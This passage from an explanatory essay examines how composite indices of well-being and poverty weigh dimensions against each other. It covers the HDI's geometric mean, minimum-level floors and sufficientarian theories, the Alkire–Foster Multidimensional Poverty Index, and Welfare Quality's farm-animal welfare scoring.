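UNDP has kept the geometric mean. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the bounds at 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and at $100 and $75,000 for income. Jagran Josh lists India's figures in the 2026 report as a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 average years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. With the 2025 bounds, the geometric mean of India's scores is 0.699 and the ordinary mean is 0.704. The published HDI of 0.700 matches the geometric mean, allowing for rounding, so the 2026 report appears to use the same formula.

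For education, UNDP takes the ordinary mean of two indicators, the schooling that children can expect and the schooling that adults have had, instead of the geometric mean it uses elsewhere. It reasons that many developing countries have poorly educated adults but are working hard to get every child into school. In Benin, UNDP's worked example, the two indicators score 0.578 and 0.213. Their ordinary mean is 0.396, while their geometric mean would be 0.351.

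Benin also shows that Zimbabwe was unusual. Benin has an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, and a year of life there is worth about $340 under the current formula and $388 under an ordinary mean. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was close to the lower bound, which was Zimbabwe's own income in 2008. A lower bound of $100 in 2010 would have raised the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe from $0.50 to about $3.70, with no change in the exponent. Ravallion was right that the formula produced an indefensible exchange rate, but UNDP could have fixed much of the problem by lowering this bound.

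Income above the upper bound of $75,000 adds nothing to a country's HDI. Nine countries, including Norway and Qatar, exceeded that level in 2023, so no increase in their incomes could make up for even a slight fall in life expectancy.

### Balanced countries and balanced lives

The HDI combines national averages, so it can't show whether the same people are both sick and poor. UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which reduces each dimension's score according to how unequally people share it. The adjustment lowers India's overall score from 0.700 to 0.490. But UNDP acknowledges that this version doesn't capture overlapping disadvantages either, because many countries have no single survey that covers all three dimensions.

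Anand thinks better surveys wouldn't be enough. Life expectancy at birth is a statistic about a group, so it makes no sense to say that one member has a higher life expectancy at birth than another. Measuring balance within each person's life would require a different health indicator, such as their current state of health.

### Subtracting a penalty

Mazziotta and Pareto, who work at Italy's national statistics institute, also created the Mazziotta–Pareto index, which penalises imbalance more directly. It equals the ordinary mean minus a penalty, which is the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean. The penalty lowers option A from 66.7 to 50.3 and C from 65 to 61.7 but leaves B at 60, so C ranks first, as it does under the geometric mean.

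Readers can see the penalty as a separate number, but raising a score can lower the total. A life with scores of 90, 20 and 20 gets 18.2, but if the 90 rises to 100, the total falls to 16.2 because the penalty grows faster than the mean. The index can therefore rank an option below one that it Pareto-dominates, which no power mean with a finite exponent and positive scores can do. This is unlikely on the scale that Mazziotta and Pareto use, where each indicator has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, because one of a region's scores would have to be at least 50 percent above the average of that region's scores.

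On that scale, the geometric mean barely penalises imbalance. In their data on five indicators for Italian regions, Valle d'Aosta's scores range from 89.4 for life expectancy to 108.1 for income, yet its geometric mean is 101.0, compared with an ordinary mean of 101.2. The penalty depends on the ratios between scores, which are all close to 1 when every score is close to 100. An index builder who uses the geometric mean to discourage imbalance therefore also has to check where zero lies on the scale.

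Mazziotta and Pareto suggest publishing a range for each region, from its lowest score to its ordinary mean. Calabria's lowest score is 81.7 and Sicily's ordinary mean is 81.6, so Calabria ranks above Sicily under every exponent of 1 or less. The order of Liguria and Valle d'Aosta depends on the exponent. Readers can therefore tell which comparisons depend on a judgement about how far high scores should compensate for low ones.

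### Several exponents on the same data

Pinar tested how much the exponent matters by scoring 213 European regions on nine equally weighted dimensions, including income, health, safety and voter turnout. As the exponent fell from 1 to 0 to −1, the average score fell from 0.70 to 0.63 to 0.56, and inequality between regions, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.10 to 0.18 to 0.26. The number of regions that would qualify for European Union development funds based on these indices also varied with the exponent, so the choice could affect public spending.

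| Country | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0 | Exponent −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Switzerland | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Czech Republic | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Estonia | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The Czech Republic and Estonia have almost the same score under the ordinary mean, but Estonia's drops to zero at an exponent of −1. This is partly because Pinar takes the lower bound for each indicator from the worst-performing regions in the data, so those regions score close to zero even if conditions there are tolerable. UNDP tries to avoid this by choosing lower bounds that it considers natural zeros, such as no schooling.

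Switzerland's fall is harder to accept. It has high scores for material well-being, yet at an exponent of −1 it ranks below the Czech Republic, most likely because few Swiss people vote in national elections. Someone who finds this ranking absurd could raise the exponent, give turnout less weight or move its lower bound. Each change would also alter the exchange rates for every other country, so those rates would be worth recalculating before choosing a change.

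## Minimum levels that must be met first

A floor is a minimum acceptable level for one dimension of well-being. People often think in terms of such minimums. For example, they want enough to eat, a safe home and at least a few friends before they compare careers. A power mean gives extra weight to low scores but sets no minimum.

### The rule and its three forms

If W is a total, such as the ordinary mean, and f₁, …, fₘ are the floors, the rule is

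maximise W(x₁, …, xₘ) subject to xᵢ ≥ fᵢ for every dimension i.

The table applies the rule to three futures, A (90, 20, 90), B (60, 60, 60) and C (80, 45, 70). The total is the ordinary mean, and every dimension has the same whole-number floor.

| Floor in every dimension | Options that meet it | Choice | Mean of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | A, B, C | A | 66.7 |
| 21 to 45 | B, C | C | 65 |
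| 46 to 60 | B | B | 60 |
| 61 or more | None | None | – |

This version treats the floor as a *hard constraint*, which excludes every option that fails it. With a floor of 61, no option remains, although B misses the floor by only one point in each dimension.

A second version gives *lexical priority* to reaching the floor. It adds up the points by which each option's scores fall below the floors, ranks options from the smallest total shortfall to the largest, and uses the mean only to break ties. With a floor of 61, the total shortfall is 3 for B, 16 for C and 41 for A, so B ranks first. If at least one option meets every floor, this version makes the same choice as the hard constraint.

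The third version subtracts a *penalty* that grows with the shortfall:

W(x) − λ × (total shortfall).

With a floor of 46 and a penalty rate λ of 1, C loses one point and scores 64, which still beats B's 60. B wins only if λ is above 5. A penalty therefore lets high scores on other dimensions make up for some shortfall below the floor, at a rate that somebody has to choose.

### The jump at the threshold

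Raising the floor from 45 to 46 changes the option selected under the hard constraint from C to B. The person gives up 20 points of health and 10 of material security for 15 points of relationships, because C's relationships score is one point below the new floor. A one-point error in measuring that score would have the same effect.

Such a jump makes sense if something important happens at the threshold. A diabetic who can't quite afford insulin is much worse off than one who just can. Friendship probably has no such point, so a sharp floor at 46 would treat two nearly identical lives very differently.

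A penalty removes the jump because the choice switches only where B and C are equally good. With λ at 1, C's total falls by one point for each point the floor rises above 45. Both options score 60 when the floor is 50, and B scores higher when the floor is above 50.

### The price of a floor

Economists can calculate the exchange rate that a floor implies, although floors often appeal because they seem to avoid such rates. For example, the person with ten free hours gains 3 points of material security from each hour of work and 2 points of relationships from each hour with friends. Without a floor, the plain sum of the two scores is highest at ten hours of work. A floor of 8 points for relationships requires four hours with friends, which leaves 18 points of security and a total of 26.

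If the floor rises to 9, the person needs another half hour with friends. Security falls by 1.5 points and relationships rise by 1, so the total falls by 0.5. This 0.5 is the floor's *Lagrange multiplier*, the amount by which the best achievable total falls for each unit the floor rises. It is zero when the floor does not affect the choice.

The multiplier also shows how to replace the floor with a price. With *f* hours spent with friends, the method adds the multiplier, μ, times the margin above the floor to the original total:

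3(10 − f) + 2f + μ(2f − 8).

With μ at 0.5, this equals 26 for every value of *f*. A lower μ would make ten hours of work the best choice, and a higher μ would make ten hours with friends the best choice. The floor is therefore needed to single out four hours, because no value of μ does so on its own.

A penalty proportional to the shortfall can lead the person to meet the floor exactly if the penalty's weight, λ, is above 0.5. The person then does worse by missing the floor than by meeting it, and gains nothing extra by exceeding it. If the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, the person stops slightly below the floor, because the last bit of shortfall adds almost no penalty.

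Whoever sets the floor at 8 has therefore accepted a trade-off in advance. They require giving up 1.5 points of security for the eighth point of relationships, but not for the ninth. That trade-off can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a better job brings 6 points of security an hour, each required point of relationships means giving up 3 points of security, and the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 2.

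A fixed weight has the opposite effect from a floor. If each point of relationships counts for 1.6 points of security, the person spends all ten hours with friends when they have the old job, and none when they have the better one. A floor instead keeps the amount of friendship steady and lets the amount of security given up for it vary. This seems safer for something a person can't easily rebuild after losing it, such as close friendship.

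### Theories of having enough

Philosophers developed the idea of a minimum level mainly to decide how to divide goods between people. In 1987 Harry Frankfurt defended the *doctrine of sufficiency*, which holds that it matters morally that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) describes his version as requiring society to maximise the number of people above the threshold. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) studies a similar count based on what people consume.

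Frankfurt's rule of counting the people who reach a threshold has serious faults. With a threshold of 45, raising one person from 44 to 45 adds to the count, but raising another from 5 to 40 doesn't. Doubling the well-being of everyone above the threshold doesn't change the count either, so the rule conflicts with Pareto dominance. Bossert and colleagues add that when there isn't enough for everyone, the rule can favour a very unequal distribution.

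Roger Crisp proposed a more careful version in 2003. He first considered giving more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In his example, a gain from level 1 to level 2 has a weight of 100, the next gain 99, and so on. Relieving the suffering of ten people, which raises each from 1 to 51, is then worth 37,750. Giving a chocolate to each of 15,000 people at level 98 raises each by one level and is worth 45,000, so this weighting favors giving out the chocolates.

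To avoid this result, Crisp gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below a threshold, where compassion is appropriate. Among those people, a benefit matters more if it is larger, reaches more people or goes to someone worse off. Above the threshold, nobody has priority. For example, Crisp sees no reason to give fine wine to the rich rather than the super-rich just because the rich have less.

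Bossert and colleagues state this kind of rule precisely. Each person below the threshold contributes

g(u) − d,

where *u* is the person's lifetime well-being. The function *g* rises with well-being but ever more slowly, so gains matter more to people who are further down. The number *d* is at least as high as any value that *g* takes below the threshold, so nobody below it contributes a positive amount. The rule adds these contributions and prefers the distribution with the higher sum. Only if the sums are equal does it compare the people at or above the threshold.

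If *d* is as low as possible, someone just below the threshold contributes almost nothing. A higher *d* adds a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold, however small the shortfall. As that penalty grows, the rule approaches Frankfurt's count. Bossert and colleagues also add a condition on transfers from one side of the threshold to the other, which leaves a smaller class of rules that never approaches Frankfurt's count.

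Crisp's threshold applies to a person's overall well-being, so it doesn't protect any particular dimension. If the ordinary mean measures well-being and the threshold is 60, option A passes with 66.7 despite scoring 20 on relationships. Nussbaum's theory is closer to a floor in each dimension. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she says every society must secure a minimum threshold in ten areas before it can claim to be even basically just.

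Levine's *Introducing the Capabilities Approach* lists Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Three concern the body (life, health and bodily integrity). Life, for example, means the ability to live out a normal human lifespan. Three concern the mind (the emotions, practical reason, and the use of the senses, imagination and thought). The other four are affiliation, play, relations with other species, and control over one's surroundings. Because Nussbaum holds that these goods differ in quality, a society can't excuse a failure in one with success in another.

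### Why no number can represent strict priority

In 1954, the economist Gerard Debreu identified a mathematical problem with lexical priority. Suppose health has priority over relationships, and each score can be any real number from 0 to 100. No function can then assign every option a real number so that better options always get higher numbers.

To see why, suppose such a function *u* exists. At any health level *h*, a relationships score of 100 is better than a score of 0, so *u*(*h*, 100) is greater than *u*(*h*, 0). For each health level, we can therefore pick a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, that lies between these two values. Any higher health level *h*′ is better than *h* whatever the relationships scores, so *u*(*h*′, 0) is greater than *u*(*h*, 100). The fraction for *h*′ is therefore greater than the fraction for *h*.

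Every health level now has a different fraction. That's impossible, because a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real number between 0 and 100, so there aren't enough fractions for all the health levels. Therefore *u* can't exist.

The formula 101 × health + relationships can represent lexical priority only because whole-number scores have gaps between them. If the scores have one decimal place, the smallest gain in health adds only 10.1, while relationships can still add as much as 100, so the weight on health must exceed 1,000. Each further decimal place multiplies the required weight by ten, so no finite weight works for a continuous scale.

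Lexical priority for reducing a shortfall has the same problem when shortfalls can take any value. A rule that checks only whether an option meets every floor avoids this problem because it has only two levels of priority. If the mean runs from 0 to 100, we can add 101 to the mean of every option that meets all the floors. Those options then come first and are still ranked among themselves by their means.

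Most real scores have few decimal places, so an index builder can usually find a weight large enough to reproduce strict priority. A more serious problem is that under strict priority, tiny differences can determine the ranking. A 0.1-point difference in health, which may be a measurement error, outweighs a 100-point difference in relationships.

### Where the line comes from

Critics object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, considers the reply that universal human goods can justify one, but finds that such thresholds are either too low or fail to accommodate people with significant cognitive disabilities. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, propose instead that people have enough when they are free from duress. Crisp thought that a threshold based on needs would be too low, and guessed that eighty years of high-quality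 life would be enough for anyone.

*Haves and Have-Nots* works in the opposite direction, deriving the threshold from a ranking that meets certain conditions. This can reveal the threshold that someone's judgements imply, but it can't show that the judgements are right.

The objection is strong against a claim that the correct floor is 45 rather than 46, but weaker against a range of floors. Every whole-number floor from 21 to 45 leads to option C, so people who disagree about the exact level may still agree on the choice. An analyst can report the range of floors that leads to each option, much as Mazziotta and Pareto report which rankings depend on the exponent.

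### Gains above the line

Another complaint is that theories of sufficiency ignore everything above the threshold. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarises the philosopher Paula Casal's influential distinction between the *positive thesis*, that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, and the *negative thesis*, that certain further principles of distribution don't matter. Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority for the worse off, but can't replace them.

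Frankfurt repeated the negative claim in 2015, when he dismissed worries about rising economic inequality as misplaced. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* criticises him and more recent defenders for keeping it. Liam Shields defends a weaker *shift thesis*, that reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. According to *Why not More Equality?*, this leaves him agnostic about inequality above the threshold, not indifferent to it.

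Maximising a total subject to floors doesn't require the negative thesis, because gains above the floors still raise the total. But a builder who wants balance as well as a minimum needs a total that rewards balance. With the plain sum, the person with ten free hours spends exactly four with friends, just enough to reach the floor of 8 points for relationships. With a sum of logarithms, they spend five hours on each activity and get 10 points for relationships, so the floor doesn't change the choice and acts only as insurance.

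### The cost of the last point

Giving absolute priority to people below a minimum threshold can require enormous sacrifices for tiny gains. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024) argues that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the threshold. A society that always puts them first would spend all its spare resources on harder and harder cases, leaving nobody able to consume above the threshold. Stein, a utilitarian critic, objects that Nussbaum's theory likewise directs huge sums to people who benefit very little.

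A minimum level can also require a large sacrifice for a small gain within one person's life. Suppose a chronically ill person scores 44 on health and 80 on both relationships and material security. An exhausting treatment would raise health to 45 but lower the other two scores to 46 each, a combined loss of 68 points. With a floor of 45 in every dimension, both the hard constraint and lexical priority require the treatment, although it lowers the mean score from 68 to 45.7.

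Crisp's exclusion of trivial benefits helps only if one point of health is trivial, and a slightly larger gain would bring the problem back. A defender of floors could instead set the threshold at a level that everyone can reach without giving up too much elsewhere. But the threshold would then depend partly on how much is given up, so setting the floor would involve a trade-off.

A penalty handles the example better, because it favors the treatment only if λ is above 22.3. Whether such a rule still counts as sufficientarian depends on the definition. Cato describes absolute priority for people below the threshold as the heart of the view. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji states the basic idea as requiring only that these people get at least some priority.

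In Crisp's chocolates example, a large enough number of small benefits can outweigh any finite weight. A single life has a fixed number of dimensions, and if their scores stop at 100, the total gain from the others is limited. A finite penalty can therefore protect a floor as strongly as anyone wants, so the example doesn't show that a single life needs absolute priority. For most dimensions of a life, a penalty with a published rate seems better than absolute priority, because readers can see how much gain in other dimensions is given up to protect the floor and object if the rate is too high.

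### Floors that cannot all be met

Sometimes no option meets every minimum, as when poor parents can't both feed their daughter and keep her in school. Stein criticizes Nussbaum for refusing to take a principled position on conflicts below the minimum, even when one choice would do far more good than another. He thinks she relies on utilitarian reasoning in such cases without saying so.

Giving priority to the floors doesn't settle these conflicts, because shortfalls can be compared in several ways. If every floor is 75, none of the three futures meets them all, and three reasonable ways of comparing the shortfalls lead to three different choices.

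| Option | Floors missed | Total shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1** | 55 | 55 |
| B | 3 | 45 | **15** |
| C | 2 | **35** | 30 |

The formula of Bossert and colleagues can produce any of these choices if we treat the three dimensions as three people and 75 as the threshold. If *g* is the square root and *d* is as low as possible, C wins. Raising *d* by 2 adds a fixed penalty of 2 for each missed floor, and A wins. If *g* is −1/*x*² and *d* is as low as possible, B wins, because this function penalises deep shortfalls much more heavily than the square root does.

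Builders who set floors therefore still need to decide how to weigh one shortfall against another, and whether the floors have equal standing. If food matters more than schooling until a child has enough to eat, the food floor can come first, but then even a tiny improvement in her diet outranks any amount of schooling. Nussbaum could rightly reply to Stein that ranking the options doesn't remove the wrong done to a child who misses school, but the family still has to choose between them.

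### Average levels and the risk of falling below

When outcomes are uncertain, a floor can apply to the average score or limit the chance of a score below the floor. Suppose a person who moves abroad has an equal chance of ending up with a relationships score of 80 or 10. The average is 45, so the move meets a floor of 45 on the average, even though the person has a 50% chance of ending up below 45.

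A *chance constraint* limits the probability of missing the floor, for example to 5 percent, and so rules out the move. A limit of zero would be too strict for most purposes, because most everyday activities carry some risk. The chance of missing at least one floor rises with the number of floors, reaching about 14 percent for three dimensions that each have an independent 5 percent risk.

A chance constraint does not account for how far someone falls below the minimum. If the minimum is 45, a 5 percent risk of a score of 44 counts the same as a 5 percent risk of a score of 0. The average shortfall, which multiplies each possible shortfall by its probability and adds the results, is 0.05 points in the first case and 2.25 in the second. But limiting the average shortfall can still allow a small chance of disaster in exchange for fewer minor shortfalls. Someone concerned about both the frequency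 and the depth of shortfalls may want to limit each separately, as well as the worst outcome.

A floor must also specify the period it applies to. Crisp imagines giving a spare cinema ticket either to someone whose life usually goes very well but who has a bad headache today, or to someone who is always as badly off as the first person is today. Compassion seems to favour the second person. But if the first person is dying in pain, it seems to favour relieving that pain, even though their life as a whole has gone far better. Crisp concludes that both the whole life and the present moment matter. For relationships, a floor on the lifetime average would allow ten lonely years after forty good ones, while a floor on each day would rule out a week alone in the mountains.

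## Counting shortfalls: poverty indices and farm-animal welfare

The simplest way to compare lives that fall below several minimum levels is to count how many each one misses. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster built a method for measuring poverty on this idea, and UNDP uses it in its global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). Welfare Quality, a European system for rating animal welfare on farms, also limits how far high scores can make up for low ones, but does so by giving extra weight to the lowest scores.

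### Two cutoffs

Alkire, Foster and colleagues describe the method in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*. Each indicator has a *deprivation cutoff* and a weight, and the weights add up to one. A person who falls below an indicator's cutoff is deprived in that indicator. Their *deprivation score* is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which they are deprived, and they count as poor if that score reaches the *poverty cutoff*.

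Their example has four people and four equally weighted indicators. The cutoffs are an income of 500, five years of schooling, adequate nutrition and access to improved sanitation. Bold type marks a deprivation. The names are not in the original.

| Person | Income | Years of schooling | Malnourished | Improved sanitation | Deprivation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 700 | 14 | No | Yes | 0 |
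| Hugo | **300** | 13 | No | **No** | 0.5 |
| Ines | **400** | **3** | **Yes** | **No** | 1 |
| Jon | 800 | **1** | No | Yes | 0.25 |

With a poverty cutoff of 0.5, Hugo and Ines are poor. The share of people who are poor, *H*, is therefore 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The average deprivation score among the poor, *A*, is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The overall measure multiplies the two:

M₀ = H × A = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

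This also equals the poor people's 6 deprivations divided by the 16 that all four people could have in total. Jon's lack of schooling doesn't count, because he isn't poor.

Multiplying by *A* makes the measure respond when a poor person's life gets worse. If Hugo had only three years of schooling, *H* would still be 0.5, but *A* would rise to 0.875 and M₀ to about 0.44.

Average intensity, *A*, can be misleading on its own because it can fall even when nobody is better off. If Jon loses his sanitation instead, he becomes poor with a score of 0.5. *H* rises to 0.75 and M₀ to 0.5, but *A* falls to 0.67 because Jon has fewer deprivations than Ines.

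The poverty cutoff can be anywhere between two extremes. Under the *union* rule, one deprivation makes a person poor, and under the *intersection* rule, only someone deprived in everything is poor. Neither rule separates the poor from everyone else very well. Alkire (2011), in *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, calculates that with the 2010 MPI's indicators, the union rule would have counted an average of 58 percent of people across 104 countries as poor, and the intersection rule 0 percent.

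### Why a surplus doesn't help

Hugo has 13 years of schooling, eight more than the cutoff requires. Under an ordinary mean, those extra years would partly make up for his low income. This method replaces every achievement with a 0 or a 1 before adding them up, so neither the extra years nor any further schooling would change his deprivation score of 0.5.

Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, defend this by saying that being well educated may not perfectly compensate for being unemployed. The method goes much further than this, since it allows no compensation from gains above a cutoff. That restriction makes more sense for a measure of poverty than for a measure of how well a life is going. Grace and a billionaire both score 0, which is fine if the aim is to find people who lack the basics.

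A gain in one dimension can still offset a loss in another. If Hugo gained sanitation but became malnourished, his score wouldn't change. The method therefore has exchange rates, but they apply to crossing a cutoff rather than to each point gained or lost.

### Deprivations in the same life

Alkire and Foster compare two societies of four people, again with four indicators. In the first, one person is deprived in all four indicators and the other three people in none. In the second, each person is deprived in just one indicator, a different one for each person. If being poor requires at least two deprivations, M₀ is 0.25 in the first society and 0 in the second.

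In both societies, a quarter of the people are deprived in each indicator, so averaging over the population first would hide the difference between them. The Human Development Index has the same limitation.

In real data, too, separate rates for two deprivations can hide how many people suffer both. Alkire describes a study by Whelan and colleagues that followed people in nine European countries over five waves of a survey. About 20 percent of people were persistently short of income and about 19 percent persistently lacked material goods, but only 9.7 percent had both problems.

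Separate averages are easier to produce, because they don't need data on every indicator for the same person. Alkire notes that they can combine a maternal death rate with a figure for child malnutrition, for example, even though the two describe different groups. But separate averages don't show whether a particular person is poor. Alkire gives the example of a man whose house has sanitation, but whose wife died in childbirth and whose young child is malnourished.

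M₀ is less sensitive to how deprivations are spread among people who are already poor. Two poor people with scores of 0.5 and 1 contribute as much to M₀ as two with 0.75 each. Someone who thinks each additional hardship is worse than the one before would need a different formula.

### The global index

The MPI applies the method to ten indicators in three equally weighted dimensions. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) assigns 1/6 to each health indicator (nutrition and child mortality) and each education indicator (years of schooling and school attendance). It assigns 1/18 to each of the six standard-of-living indicators, which include electricity, drinking water and cooking fuel.

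The poverty cutoff is one third. A person can reach it with two deprivations in health or education, with one of those and three in standard of living, or with all six in standard of living. The index gives everyone in a household the same score. If one school-aged child isn't attending school, for example, every member counts as deprived in school attendance. The MPI therefore shows which hardships occur together in a household but can miss inequality within it, such as when a family feeds its sons better than its daughters.

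UNDP counts 1.2 billion people as poor, which is 18.9 percent of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered. Just over half of the poor are children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4 percent of people are poor.

The number of people in multidimensional poverty has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). It is 51.5 million higher than in the previous update on a like-for-like basis, but 15.8 million of that increase comes from new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey. The rest comes from changes in poverty rates, demographic shifts and differences in which indicators each survey covered. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people who were poor fell while the number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. The increase is therefore weak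 evidence that life has become harder for the average person in the countries covered.

A single total can also hide different kinds of poverty, but M₀ is easy to break down by indicator. Alkire and Foster use surveys from 2006 and 2007 to compare the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which both had an M₀ of 0.39. Nutrition accounted for 21.6 percent of the total in Madhya Pradesh but only 7.2 percent in Congo, where school attendance contributed most. A government can therefore use the total to compare regions and the breakdown to decide what to do in each.

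### Near misses and deep shortfalls

Critics object that counting ignores how far below a cutoff someone is. With a cutoff of 50, scores of 20 and 45 both count as one deprivation. Raising the first person from 20 to 49 would leave M₀ unchanged, while raising the second from 45 to 50 would lower it if that person was poor. A government that wanted to improve its figures would therefore do best to help people just below a cutoff.

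Alkire and colleagues reply that many indicators are *ordinal*: their levels have an order but no meaningful distances between them. Suppose a survey rates people's health as very poor, poor, fair or good, and the cutoff is "fair". If the researcher numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, "poor" falls short of the cutoff by a third. If the numbers are 1, 2, 5 and 6, it falls short by 60 percent. Both sets of numbers preserve the order, so the size of the shortfall is arbitrary. M₀ is the same under both because it uses only the order, in which "poor" is below "fair".

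When an indicator does have meaningful distances and a natural zero, as income does, the method can include depth. For a cutoff *z* and an achievement *x* below it, the gap is

(z − x) ÷ z.

A variant called M₁ replaces each deprivation's 1 with this gap, and M₂ replaces it with the gap squared. The table shows all three measures for two of the futures described earlier, A (90, 20, 90) and C (80, 45, 70), treating each as one person's life. The three dimensions have equal weights and a cutoff of 50, and a person with at least one deprivation counts as poor.

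| Future | Relationships score | Gap | M₀ | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| C | 45 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

A and C are equally bad under M₀, but A is 6 times worse under M₁ and 36 times worse under M₂.

The reply about ordinal data supports using M₀ for the MPI, where most of the indicators are yes-or-no questions. The argument is weak for income or years of schooling, because counting throws away information that the researcher already has.

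### Should anyone add deprivations together?

In *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, Ravallion agrees that poverty involves more than a lack of money but doubts that any single index can capture it. He distinguishes between adding up people's attainments, using market prices where appropriate, and adding up their deprivations, using weights the analyst chooses. He would rather have a credible set of separate indices.

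The MPI's weights show why this worries him. The death of a child has a weight of 1/6, and so do three deprivations in standard of living together. A household that has lost a child in the past five years therefore gets the same score as one that has no electricity, cooks with wood and shares a toilet with its neighbours. Neither household counts as poor unless it has other deprivations too. Few people would accept this trade-off if asked about it directly.

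Alkire and Foster respond that their method is for cases in which nobody has a convincing way to combine attainments. If someone had one, they say, it would be better to calculate each person's total and apply a single cutoff to it. Market prices can't provide a way to combine most of these indicators, since no market sells literacy or a child's survival. They also point out that ordinary poverty statistics imply trade-offs just as strange. The share of people below an income line stays the same if a poor person loses almost everything and a rich person gains a dollar, yet governments still report that figure prominently.

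Income statistics have similar flaws, but that doesn't make the MPI's weights any more reasonable. Alkire's better argument is that separate indices can't show how many hardships fall on the same people. Ravallion could publish the overlaps without a total, but ten yes-or-no indicators produce 1,024 possible combinations. Shortening that list to "people with four or more deprivations" already treats every deprivation as equal, so anyone summarising the overlaps has to choose weights. Alkire wants the index to supplement the separate figures, not replace them.

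### Rating a farm

Animal scientists face a similar problem when they inspect a farm. A herd may have plenty of food but many lame cows, and a buyer or regulator may want one rating. In 2009, Welfare Quality, an EU-funded research project, published protocols for producing such a rating.

The protocols combine information in stages. Inspectors start with about 30 measures for dairy cows, such as the percentage that are lame or very thin and the number of working drinkers. They use these measures to score up to 12 *criteria* from 0 to 100, including absence of prolonged thirst, absence of injuries and expression of social behaviour. The criterion scores are then combined into scores for four *principles*: good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour. The four principle scores determine the farm's overall class.

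Most Welfare Quality measures are percentages of the herd, so the method averages over animals before it combines dimensions. It therefore can't distinguish a herd in which the same cows are both lame and thin from one in which different cows have each problem. The Alkire–Foster method would treat those two herds very differently.

### Combining 20 and 80

Welfare Quality combines criterion scores into principle scores using the *Choquet integral*, an average that can give low scores extra weight. It assigns a weight to each criterion and to every group of criteria. All the criteria together have a weight of 1, but their individual weights don't have to add up to 1.

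Suppose a principle has two criteria, with scores of 20 and 80, and each criterion alone has a weight of 0.2. The calculation starts from the lower score, which both criteria reach. Only one criterion goes beyond 20, so the remaining 60 points count at that criterion's own weight:

20 + 0.2 × (80 − 20) = 32.

The ordinary mean is 50. A weight of 0.5 for each criterion would give that mean, and a weight of 0 would give the lowest score, 20. The weight therefore has a similar effect to the exponent of a power mean.

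Each point on the lower score adds 0.8 to the total and each point on the higher score adds 0.2, so one point of the lower is worth four of the higher. This rate stays the same however low the lower score is, whereas under the geometric mean it rises as that score approaches zero. Compensation is limited because the higher score can only rise from 80 to its maximum of 100, which offsets a fall in the lower score from 20 to 15.

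With three criteria, the calculation starts from the lowest score, adds the rise to the middle score at the weight of the pair that reaches it, and adds the rise to the highest score at the weight of that criterion alone. If single criteria have a weight of 0.2 and pairs have 0.5, the three futures come out as follows:

- A (90, 20, 90): 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 55
- B (60, 60, 60): 60
- C (80, 45, 70): 45 + 0.5 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 59.5

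B narrowly wins. This flexibility requires more weights, six for three criteria and fourteen for four. Welfare Quality's designers chose their weights by asking experts to score imaginary farms.

### From four principles to one class

The last stage doesn't average anything. It combines floors with a count of how many principles do well.

| Class | All four principles score above | In addition |
|---|---|---|
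| Excellent | 55 | Two score above 80 |
| Enhanced | 20 | Two score above 55 |
| Acceptable | 10 | Three score above 20 |
| Not classified | – | The farm meets none of these standards |

The protocol allows a margin of five points, so that a farm with 50 doesn't lose its class for missing a cutoff of 55.

A farm with principle scores of 85, 90, 60 and 14 is rated only "acceptable", although its mean is about 62. A farm with scores of 60, 60, 25 and 25 gets the higher rating of "enhanced", although its mean is only 42.5. High scores can't make up for one very low score, but the rule doesn't require high scores on every principle.

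### Do a few measures decide the class?

Limiting how far good scores can offset bad ones can let a single measure largely determine the overall result. In *Navigating the iceberg*, Heath and colleagues (2014) found that the criterion for prolonged thirst alone predicted the overall welfare class of almost nine in ten of the dairy farms they studied in England and Wales. That criterion is based on the number and cleanliness of water points, not on signs of thirst in the cows.

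De Graaf and colleagues (2017), in *Trained-user opinion about Welfare Quality measures and integrated scoring of dairy cattle welfare*, found a similar pattern in 491 European herds. Six measures were enough to predict well which herds were classed as "enhanced", and four were enough to predict which were "not classified". The researchers also asked people trained in the protocol to rank the measures by importance. Measures of drinkers ranked near the bottom but had the most influence on a herd's class, while lameness and mortality ranked near the top but had less influence.

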